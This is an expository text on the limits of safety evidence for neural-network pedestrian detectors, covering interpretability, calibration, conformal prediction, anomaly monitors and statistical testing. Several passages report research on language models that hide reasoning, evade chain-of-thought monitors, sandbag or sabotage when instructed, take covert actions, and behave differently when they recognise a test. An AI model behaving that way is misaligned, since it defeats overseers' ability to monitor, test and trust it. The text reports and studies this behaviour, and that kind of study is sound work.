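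In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers should use models that are interpretable from the start when a decision can do serious harm. An explanation that matched a black box on every input could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and its users may not know which. She also disputes that a model must be opaque to be accurate, particularly when the columns of its data have a meaning. The tyre noise classifier supports her view, since its readable prototype helped its developers argue that it was safe.

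The usual reply is that no known readable model handles images as well as an opaque network, so a car that used one would detect fewer people. Rudin gives computer vision as one of her examples, and researchers have since tried several ways to build readable image models. In a concept bottleneck model, a network first scores an image for concepts that people can name, and a simple final layer classifies the image from those scores alone. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models are often less accurate than opaque ones and are rarely competitive in practice.

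They also found that many recent versions ignore their concepts. Let f(x) be the features a network extracts from an image, W_c the weights that turn them into concept scores, and W_f the weights of the final layer. If there is no nonlinear step between the two, then

W_f (W_c f(x)) = (W_f W_c) f(x)

which is an ordinary linear classifier on the features, whatever names the concepts have. Models of this kind scored above 85% on a 100-category version of ImageNet when the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. A reviewer who saw only the accuracy would have had no reason to doubt the explanations. Tapli and colleagues propose adding a nonlinear step and training the model to imitate an opaque one, which narrows the accuracy gap.

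Some models classify an image by its similarity to learned prototypes. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) notes that people usually can't predict what such a model will treat as similar, and cites work from 2025 in which a model represented birds using only prototypes of cars. Its method starts from a classifier that assigns each category at most five features, with no weights to interpret. Some of those features still responded to unrelated things, so the method splits each one into separate concepts. On a mixture of bird and car photographs, splitting separated the two concepts in every feature that had responded to both.

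In all these models, only the last step is readable. A reviewer might learn that a detector reported a person because it found "legs", but a deep network still determines what counts as legs. The models also classify whole images and don't locate people in a street. Rudin's argument therefore gives engineers a good reason to use readable models for tabular data and simple signals, and to keep the code that processes the detector's output readable, but it doesn't yet give them a replacement for the detector.

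### Taking networks apart

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the parts of a trained network compute. Its basic difficulty is that individual units often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction that overlaps with the others.

Suppose two units have to represent wheelchairs, umbrellas and prams. The network can assign them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point as far apart as possible. To detect a feature, a later unit multiplies the two activations by that feature's direction, adds the results and applies ReLU. If the image contains only a wheelchair, the sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU removes the two negative ones. If it contains a wheelchair and an umbrella, the sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each registers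 at half strength. Superposition therefore causes little trouble as long as the features rarely occur together, but someone in a wheelchair holding an umbrella may be harder to detect. A reviewer who examined one unit at a time would find no unit that represents only wheelchairs.

Sparse autoencoders try to undo this. They are autoencoders that expand a list of activations h into a much longer list z instead of squeezing it:

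z = ReLU(W₁h + b),  ĥ = W₂z

Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ. The second term pushes most entries of z to zero, in the hope that each remaining entry stands for one recognisable feature. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used this method to find millions of features in a version of the company's language model Claude, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified that feature, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

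Results since then have been mixed. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers used a related method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas at an intermediate step, and when they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. They reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

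That same month, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear model fitted directly to the activations did better, and the team made work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. More generally, Norrenbrock and colleagues say that such methods match parts of a network with concepts people understand, but cannot explain the whole representation or the whole prediction. When developers make the network run on the cleaned-up features, it performs noticeably worse.

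A newer method from Anthropic returns to the gradient idea. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a small change in a model's activations at layer l would change its activations at the last layer, for the current token and later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

J_l = E[∂h_final / ∂h_l]

The method that Gurnee and colleagues call the Jacobian lens multiplies the activations at layer l by J_l, then applies the model's usual output step. This gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce, now or later. The list often contains words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, the list included "halfway" and "done".

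In safety evaluations, the list sometimes included "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised that it was being tested. Suppressing these representations could bring out hidden malicious behaviour. This is a problem for behavioural tests, because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently in use. The lens also listed words such as "secretly" and "trick" for a model that had been deliberately trained to write malicious code, even when that model's visible behaviour was unremarkable.

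Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring. It can identify only concepts that are single tokens, and it lists them without showing how they relate. Some lists make no sense to a reader. Well-practised computations can bypass the representations it detects, so a harmful behaviour that training has reinforced often enough might bypass them too. The lens also needs a vocabulary, which a pedestrian detector lacks.

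### Models that reason in text

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A developer can read these steps or have another model monitor them. This helps only if the text reflects the computation that produces the answer, and the two can differ. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found that one path estimated the total and another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools of carrying the one.

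In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and their written reasoning justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions for newer models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its chain of thought mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1.

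However, a model can use such a hint without writing out any steps. Later in 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that harder tasks do require the model to work through the steps in text. In their experiments, models struggled to hide their intentions on such tasks without substantial help. Monitoring the text therefore seems more useful for catching complicated plans than for explaining quick judgements, and recognising a person in a camera image is more like a quick judgement.

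Newer models may weaken this safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when the company released GPT-6 Astra in September, acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. The model's system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

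OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But part of this evidence comes from monitoring, and a low count of flags is harder to interpret when a model is better at evading monitors.

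According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were also alarmed that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. This lets the model do more computation without producing any text. The experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people cannot follow models' reasoning at all.

### Opaque doctors and medicines

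Some people object that safety engineers ask too much when they want to understand how a network works. They point out that nobody can read a driver's brain, and that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often accepts treatments because evidence shows they work, even when nobody understands why, and that it should be willing to judge AI systems the same way.

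People accept some opaque drugs and drivers as safe, so opacity alone does not rule out a safety case. But they rely on a good deal of background knowledge when they do. Every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule, whereas a retrained detector is a new function. A short driving test is informative because people see in much the same way. If someone recognises pedestrians for half an hour, the examiner can assume that they will also recognise a person who is crouching or wearing a costume. We have no such basis for trusting a network. D'Amour and colleagues showed that even networks trained the same way, with the same test score, can behave differently in new conditions.

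Judging a detector the way we judge medicines also sets a demanding standard for testing. A drug company has to run controlled trials before approval, and doctors continue to report side effects afterwards. The detector's manufacturer would need similarly strong evidence of how it performs on the road.

### Finding faults and ruling them out

Explanations are already useful for finding faults. Suppose a pedestrian detector's heat maps often highlight the road surface under people's feet. The team erases the crossing stripes from 500 test images, and the miss rate rises from 2% to 9%. The team has found that the detector uses the stripes as a shortcut, similar to those that inspection has exposed in medical images, and can collect more images of people away from crossings. The change in the miss rate is the evidence for the fault, so it doesn't matter whether the heat maps were faithful. If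 the miss rate had stayed at 2%, the team would have ruled out only a strong dependence on stripes in images like those 500.

A clean inspection is much weaker evidence. How much it should reassure anyone depends on how likely the method was to find a fault if there was one. Suppose engineers think there is a 20% chance that a detector has a serious shortcut, and their inspection would find it 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance of a shortcut is still

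0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 9%

If the inspection would find only one shortcut in ten, the chance is still about 18%, so the engineers have learned almost nothing.

Nobody knows this detection rate for real detectors. Researchers can estimate it by planting faults and checking whether a method finds them, which is roughly what Gurnee and colleagues did with two models trained to misbehave. Two models are too few to give a rate, and planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise naturally in training. A team could plant many different faults in copies of its own detector and report how many its inspectors found without knowing what to look for. That would give a safety case a measured detection rate, but only for the kinds of fault the team had thought to plant.

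## Confidence scores and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

Even if inspection can't rule out faults in a detector, a warning that a particular output is probably wrong would be very useful. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of a car that should rely more on its other sensors when deciding whether to brake if its network can't confidently tell whether something is in the way. Willers and colleagues add the options of an emergency manoeuvre or a handover to the driver. The car could also slow down, which gives the detector more frames in which to find a person.

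The softmax probability of each detection is the obvious source for such a warning, but training tends to push it too high. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, the optimiser can still reduce the loss by making the network more confident. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss on that image from 0.105 to 0.010. The extra confidence is justified on the training images, where nearly all the answers are right, but it carries over to new images, where some answers are wrong. Guo and colleagues observed this in a network trained on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its logarithmic loss on the same images rose.

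### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of its predictions with confidence 0.8 are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a tester sorts n predictions into bins by confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

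Suppose a detector reports 600 detections at a confidence of 0.95, of which 85% are right, and 400 at 0.70, of which 65% are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05. Weighting each gap by its share of the detections gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

Calibration matters because it lets engineers calculate which detections to act on. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, use λ for the number of false alarms a team would accept to avoid one miss. If a box shows a real person with probability p, discarding it has an expected cost of λp, and keeping it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The car should therefore keep the box if

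p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

With λ = 19, the cut-off is 0.05. If the detector gives a score of 0.04 to boxes that are right 10% of the time, the car discards detections of people that it should have kept.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence scores will be lower when a detector is less reliable. Suppose a detector gives every detection a confidence of 0.9 and is right 94% of the time by day and 54% at night. If one detection in ten occurs at night, the detector is right 90% of the time overall and its ECE is zero, even though its confidence is no lower at night. ECE also depends on the number of bins used to calculate it. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that the number of bins affected whether the more accurate networks in one family looked better or worse calibrated.

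### Correcting the scores

Temperature scaling is a simple correction for overconfidence. It divides every score (or logit) by the same number T before applying softmax:

pₖ = exp(sₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 0.94 at a temperature of T = 1 and 0.74 at T = 2. Developers choose the T that minimises the logarithmic loss on a validation set. Changing T doesn't change the order of the classes, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same.

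In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that ECE was typically between 4% and 10%, and that temperature scaling removed most of it on their image data. They also found that larger networks tended to be worse calibrated, which suggested that the problem would grow. Minderer and colleagues then examined 180 models and found that some newer families, including vision transformers, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the older networks. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) report that the newest image classifiers they tested were underconfident, or right more often than their scores implied.

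| Network and test images | Study | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | Guo and colleagues | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | Guo and colleagues | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | Hekler and colleagues | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | Hekler and colleagues | 9.4% | 1.6% |

The two studies bin the predictions differently, so small differences between their results mean little. Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may be an advantage in medicine, where caution is often preferable. It is not obviously an advantage in a pedestrian detector, because the car ignores boxes whose score is too low.

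### Calibration in new conditions

Temperature scaling assumes that the validation images come from the same source as the images the network will process in use. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared methods for estimating uncertainty when this assumption fails. According to a summary by Minderer and colleagues, both accuracy and calibration got worse under distribution shift, and methods that improved calibration on familiar data did not necessarily improve it on shifted data.

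Training explains much of this. The loss rewards suitable confidence on the training images, but it does not determine how far the scores should fall in fog if those images show none. If accuracy drops from 90% to 60% and average confidence drops only from 90% to 80%, a previously calibrated network has become badly overconfident. A value of T chosen on clear images cannot correct this, because T stays the same in all conditions.

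Hekler and colleagues found that the newest classifiers, unlike older ones, became better calibrated as the images were more heavily damaged. These classifiers were underconfident to begin with, and the damage raised their confidence relative to their accuracy, which happened to offset the underconfidence. Temperature scaling removes that offset. For the EVA network, it improved calibration on ordinary images but increased the ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two strongest levels of damage. When Hekler and colleagues trained the new architectures further on photographs of skin, calibration got worse with damage, as it does in older models. A team therefore can't assume that its own detector will behave like the published ImageNet models.

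The survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that recalibrating a detector for a new city or season is difficult without labelled images from that setting, and that calibration errors can differ by class, object size and region.

### People without a score

Detectors have a further problem that classifiers don't. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in other conditions. These are the results for three of them:

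| Detector | ECE, clear day | ECE, night | People found, clear day | People found, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.014 | 55% | 36% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.256 | 59% | 39% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.579 | 55% | 31% |

The night images came from a different collection, so darkness may not account for the whole decline. YOLO11m looks slightly better calibrated at night, even though it missed 64% of people, up from 45%. The ECE covers only the boxes a detector reports. As *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out, a missed object has no confidence score, so it can't count as an overconfident error.

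The same review notes that detectors produce many boxes with scores near zero, which weakens the measure. Suppose a detector outputs 9,000 boxes at a confidence of 0.01, of which 1% are right, and 1,000 at 0.90, of which 70% are right. The ECE is only 0.02, but the car acts on the confident detections, and those are wrong three times as often as their scores imply.

For emergency braking, the more urgent question is often whether the road ahead is empty. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) observes that object detectors provide no explicit uncertainty for areas outside their own boxes, and calls the lack of suitable methods a major gap in safety and research. Without an uncertainty estimate for those areas, the detector's output gives a car no basis for slowing down when it is unclear whether one of them is empty.

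### Uncertain data and uncertain models

Willers and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a network may be unable to make an accurate prediction. The image may not contain enough information, for instance because of motion blur. This causes aleatoric uncertainty, which more training images of the same quality won't remove, although a better camera helps with blur. The network may also have had too few relevant training examples. This causes epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce. For example, photographs of wheelchair users help a detector that has never trained on any.

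A single softmax score doesn't separate the two, but an ensemble can give some indication. Developers train several networks with different random starting weights and average their probabilities. Suppose there are two networks:

- On a blurred image, both give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5. The average is 0.5, and the networks agree that the image is ambiguous.
- On a picture of someone in a carnival costume, one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01. The average is again 0.5, but each network is confident and they contradict each other.

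Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, quantifies the difference. The entropy of the averaged prediction is 1 bit in both cases. The average entropy of the separate predictions is 1 bit for the blurred image and 0.08 bits for the costume. The 0.92-bit gap for the costume measures how much the separate predictions disagree, and engineers use it as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Disagreement tends to rise on unfamiliar images. D'Amour's two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed roughly twice as often on photographs of objects in unusual settings. Methods that average over several models also held up comparatively well under shift in the comparison by Ovadia and colleagues. But networks trained on the same images can share a flaw, such as relying on legs, in which case their agreement is falsely reassuring.

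Five networks also need about five times the computation of one. Willers and colleagues describe an alternative called Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a single network several times with different units randomly switched off and compares the results. This avoids training and storing extra networks, but the car still has to run the network several times on every frame.

### Confidence far from the training data

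Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that ReLU classifiers, unlike Gaussian processes, can become more confident as inputs get further from their training examples. Their argument relies on the fact that a ReLU network has only finitely many linear regions:

1. If we multiply an input by an ever larger number, it moves outwards along a straight line and eventually stays in one region.
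2. From then on, the class scores change in proportion to the distance. Unless the leading classes grow at exactly the same rate, the gap between them grows without limit, and softmax gives one class a probability approaching 1.

The tiny network from the worked training example shows the effect. With its starting weights, it gives the input (1, 2) a score of 0.5 and a probability of 62% for "pedestrian". It gives (10, 20) a score of 5 and a probability of 99.3%, even if no training example was near that input. Temperature scaling only slows the rise in confidence, because a score divided by 2 still grows without limit as the inputs get larger.

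The proof shows that a safety case can't rely on a ReLU network's raw scores to fall as inputs become less familiar. The detector won't necessarily be confident about any particular strange object, because camera pixels have a maximum value and so no photograph can be infinitely far from the training data.

### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction adds a statistical guarantee to a model without requiring its scores to be calibrated. Instead of one answer, the system outputs a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. For a classifier, a common version works as follows:

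1. The team sets aside n labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. For each example, it computes 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct class. A high value means the model did badly.
3. It sorts these values from low to high and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call this value q.
4. For a new input, the system outputs every class with a probability of at least 1 − q.

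With 99 examples and α = 0.1, q is the 90th value. If q is 0.8, the system outputs every class with a probability of at least 0.2. If an object gets 0.55 for "pedestrian", 0.40 for "cyclist" and 0.05 for "road sign", the set is "pedestrian or cyclist", and the car can prepare for either.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new example is exchangeable with the 99 others, meaning that every ordering of the 100 examples is equally likely, its value is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is therefore among the lowest 90 with probability at least 90%, and in that case the set contains the right class. The argument works for any model, though a poor model produces large sets that are of little use to the car.

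This version covers only objects that the detector has already found. To limit misses, Taylor and colleagues apply a related method, conformal risk control, to the confidence threshold. Let R(τ) be the average share of objects missed per calibration image when the threshold is τ. The method picks the highest τ for which

(n/(n + 1)) · R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 calibration images and a limit of 20% missed objects, the threshold must be set so that at most 19.2% of objects in those images are missed. The expected share of missed objects in a new image is then at most 20%, provided the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images.

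A detection threshold set in one condition often fails to keep misses within budget in another. When Taylor and colleagues set the threshold on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night, well over the 20% budget. Separate thresholds for night images brought the misses back within budget but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. An emergency braking system could hardly use such output, and even a 20% miss rate would be far too high. Separate thresholds also require the car to identify the current conditions, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried did not reliably detect fog.

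Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over all conditions, so it can hide a large difference in performance between day and night. Lowering the threshold also can't recover an object if the detector produces no matching box for it. Taylor and colleagues cite an earlier study of railway signals in which two of three detectors could not meet the chosen budget for this kind of reason. Some versions of the guarantee cover data that is not exchangeable, but they depend on how much the old and new conditions differ, and nobody knows in advance how different the roads will be next winter, for example.

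### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to detect the change itself. Abrecht and colleagues suggest monitoring for unseen data, such as a kind of stop sign missing from training, as a possible safeguard. Such a monitor is often called an out-of-distribution detector. It scores how unusual an input is and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The score might be the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, the disagreement within an ensemble, or the distance between the network's internal description of the image and those of the training images. The simplest monitors treat a low softmax probability as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

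A monitor can miss an unfamiliar input or raise a false alarm on a familiar one. Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces false alarms but lets more unfamiliar inputs through. Suppose one frame in 10,000 shows something unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 95% of such frames and 1% of ordinary ones. At ten frames per second, an hour of driving has 36,000 frames. The monitor flags about three of the four or so unfamiliar frames, along with 360 ordinary ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are genuine. Slowing down slightly for each alarm might be tolerable, but handing over to the driver six times a minute would not be.

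Those invented rates are generous. In OpenOOD, a 2023 comparison of many methods by Jingyang Zhang and colleagues, the best methods for a standard ImageNet classifier had an AUC of only around 0.8 when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar categories. They did much better on images that were obviously different, but a person in an unusual posture is more like the images that resembled familiar categories.

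A team can also measure the false alarm rate more reliably than the missed alarm rate. It can estimate false alarms by driving ordinary routes, but to estimate missed alarms it needs a representative sample of unfamiliar inputs. If it had one, it could have added those images to the training set. In practice, teams test with unfamiliar objects they have chosen, such as animals or fallen furniture, and the results may not apply to what later appears on the road.

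If the monitor is itself a neural network, it has the same weaknesses as the detector. It depends on its training data, engineers can't read its design, and an adversary may be able to fool it. Willers and colleagues make this last point about networks that detect attacks, whose robustness needs an argument too. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that networks trained to estimate how probable an image is, using CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to those photographs. A monitor that uses the detector's internal features can also miss the same things as the detector. For example, if those features don't distinguish a dark coat from the road behind it, both will process the image as an empty road.

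A light sensor with a hand-written limit avoids most of these weaknesses, but it covers only a condition that somebody thought of. No monitor of this kind directly measures whether the detector is wrong. A network may classify a new kind of sign correctly but miss a person in a scene much like thousands in its training set. An alarm is therefore a reason for caution, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the detector has found everybody.

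### Language models that guess

Language models often state false answers confidently, and Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that training and testing encourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the probability of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 75% for a penalty of three points. OpenAI illustrated the problem that year with a test of short factual questions. Its older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy alone would put the older model first, although it made almost three times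 as many errors. In November 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis published a benchmark that subtracts points for wrong answers. Only three of the models it tested scored above zero, so the rest gave more wrong answers than right ones.

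## How much testing can show

A detector's scores don't reliably show when it is wrong, so the team has to test it on many people and count the misses. The best possible result is no misses, and how much that proves depends mainly on the number of trials.

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. It then passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the failure rate is below p, the team needs enough trials that a system with failure rate p would pass them all with a probability of at most 1 − C:

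n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below p takes n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) trials without a failure. For small p, the numerator is about −3 and the denominator is about −p, so n is about 3/p. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 trials if one failure occurs.

The 95% means that a detector with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass the test only 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a detector that passes is good enough. Good detectors also often fail the test. One with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure.

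The pedestrian detector in the earlier example is allowed to miss at most one in a hundred of the people who require emergency braking, so the team needs about 300 such encounters without a miss to show that it meets this limit. The car meets one of these people every 100,000 kilometres, so 300 encounters would take about 30 million kilometres of ordinary driving. The team could stage 300 encounters with dummies on a test track in a few weeks, but this would measure how often the detector misses dummies on a track, which may differ from how often it misses people on the road.

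### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation engineers commonly require that a catastrophic failure happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the same formula, showing this takes three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years for a single unit. A thousand units running day and night would still need about 340 years.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that testing therefore cannot establish such low rates for software. They also considered whether redundancy could avoid the problem. If two programs each failed independently in one hour out of 32,000, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Testing each program separately would take only about 11 years. But the team would also have to show that the failures are independent by measuring how often both programs fail together, and that rate is too low to test. The same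 problem arises when a car combines a camera detector with a lidar detector.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the formula to self-driving cars in a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no more dangerous than human drivers. That would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving around the clock at 25 mph. Showing that the cars were 20% safer would take about 5 billion miles, according to the RAND study as cited in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

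### What a robotaxi fleet has shown

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the places where its cars drive most.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
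| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The latest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists is its own study of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the study's largest reduction in crash rate compared with the human benchmarks was for collisions between vehicles at intersections.

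An independent study reached a similar conclusion. Robotaxi operators had to report almost any contact, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. Waymo corrects for this by adjusting the human injury rate upward. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) instead read the descriptions of 736 crashes of automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. On this measure, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers. The judgements are subjective, the mileage figures come from Waymo, and the study is still a preprint. However, both corrections for under-reporting leave a large reduction.

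Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test deaths separately. The American road death rate has been about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, human drivers would cover 56.7 million miles without a death about half the time, so a record of no deaths over that distance shows very little.

At the same rate, we would expect three or four deaths over 271.3 million miles. Federal reports on Waymo crashes from June 2025 to May 2026 include one death, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* on the news site tucson.com. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road, and was hit by another car. Even if this were the only death in all 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have one death or none over that distance between 11% and 20% of the time. This calculation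 is rough because the national rate also includes freeways and country roads.

The data on serious injuries are much stronger. Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death. At the human rate, they would have had about 58. Many of the things that cause serious injuries also cause deaths, so the death rate is probably lower too. This inference would fail if the cars had some rare fault that usually killed people.

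The crash rates are also weak evidence about other conditions or other companies' cars. They cover cities with hardly any snow, and Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison.

### When the trials are worth less than they seem

The formula assumes independent trials, but consecutive frames of a video are nearly copies of one another. Statisticians often estimate the effective number of trials in such data as

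n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of frames in each clip and ρ is the correlation between results within a clip. Suppose a detector makes no mistakes on 30,000 frames, which come from 200 clips of 150 frames. If ρ is 0.9, the effective number of trials is about 222. The test then supports a failure rate below roughly 1 in 74, where 30,000 independent trials would have supported 1 in 10,000. This is only an approximation for a test without failures, since the team can't estimate ρ from misses that never happened. A simpler and safer choice is to count each encounter with a person as one trial, provided the encounters aren't all on the same street.

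The trials must also represent actual use. Suppose the 30,000 trials are independent encounters, but only 300 happen at night. With no misses, the night-time trials support only the claim that the miss rate at night is below 1%. If 30% of encounters in actual use happen at night, the overall miss rate could be as high as about 0.3%, thirty times the limit the team thought it had shown.

The third assumption is that the system stays the same. A retrained detector is a new function, so strictly speaking the count restarts at zero. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because each release alone has too little data. The pooled figure is a fair measure of how the service has performed so far, but the newest release may be better or worse. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that each software version needs some road testing of its own, even when reliability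 has been improving from version to version.

### Models that recognise a test

Some general-purpose models can tell that they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published measurements of how much this affects test results. They had trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. In their tests, the training reduced the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

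However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test, and did so more often after the training. When the researchers edited the reasoning, covert actions became rarer if it treated the situation as a test and more common if it didn't. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

The problem arose again when Apollo examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 for the system card that Anthropic published in February 2026. The model frequently remarked that it was being tested, so Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

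If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, as the Jacobian lens experiments suggested can happen, even 30,000 recognisable tests are weak evidence of how often it fails in use. Running more of them doesn't help, but testers can make the tests more realistic or examine records of real use.

### Misses at 10 metres and at 500

Average test scores, like the standard training loss, usually give every person the same weight. Willers and colleagues point out that failing to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away will almost certainly not affect the safety of a car at 30 km/h, yet common metrics count it the same as missing someone directly in front of the car. They conclude that the usual scores make a detector look less safe than it is. Average scores can also hide the fact that a detector is dangerous. In an invented example, two detectors are tested on 900 people at 500 metres and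 100 people at 10 metres.

| | Missed at 500 m | Missed at 10 m | Plain miss rate | Weighted miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 90 | 1 | 9.1% | 2.4% |
| Detector B | 40 | 10 | 5.0% | 9.2% |

B has the better plain average but misses ten times as many of the people the car is about to hit. The last column weights misses the same way as the severity-weighted training loss. It shows the total weight of the people missed divided by the total weight of everyone in the test. Here each person's weight is one divided by the number of seconds the car would take to reach them. At 10 metres per second, the weight is 1 for someone 10 metres away and 0.02 for someone 500 metres away.

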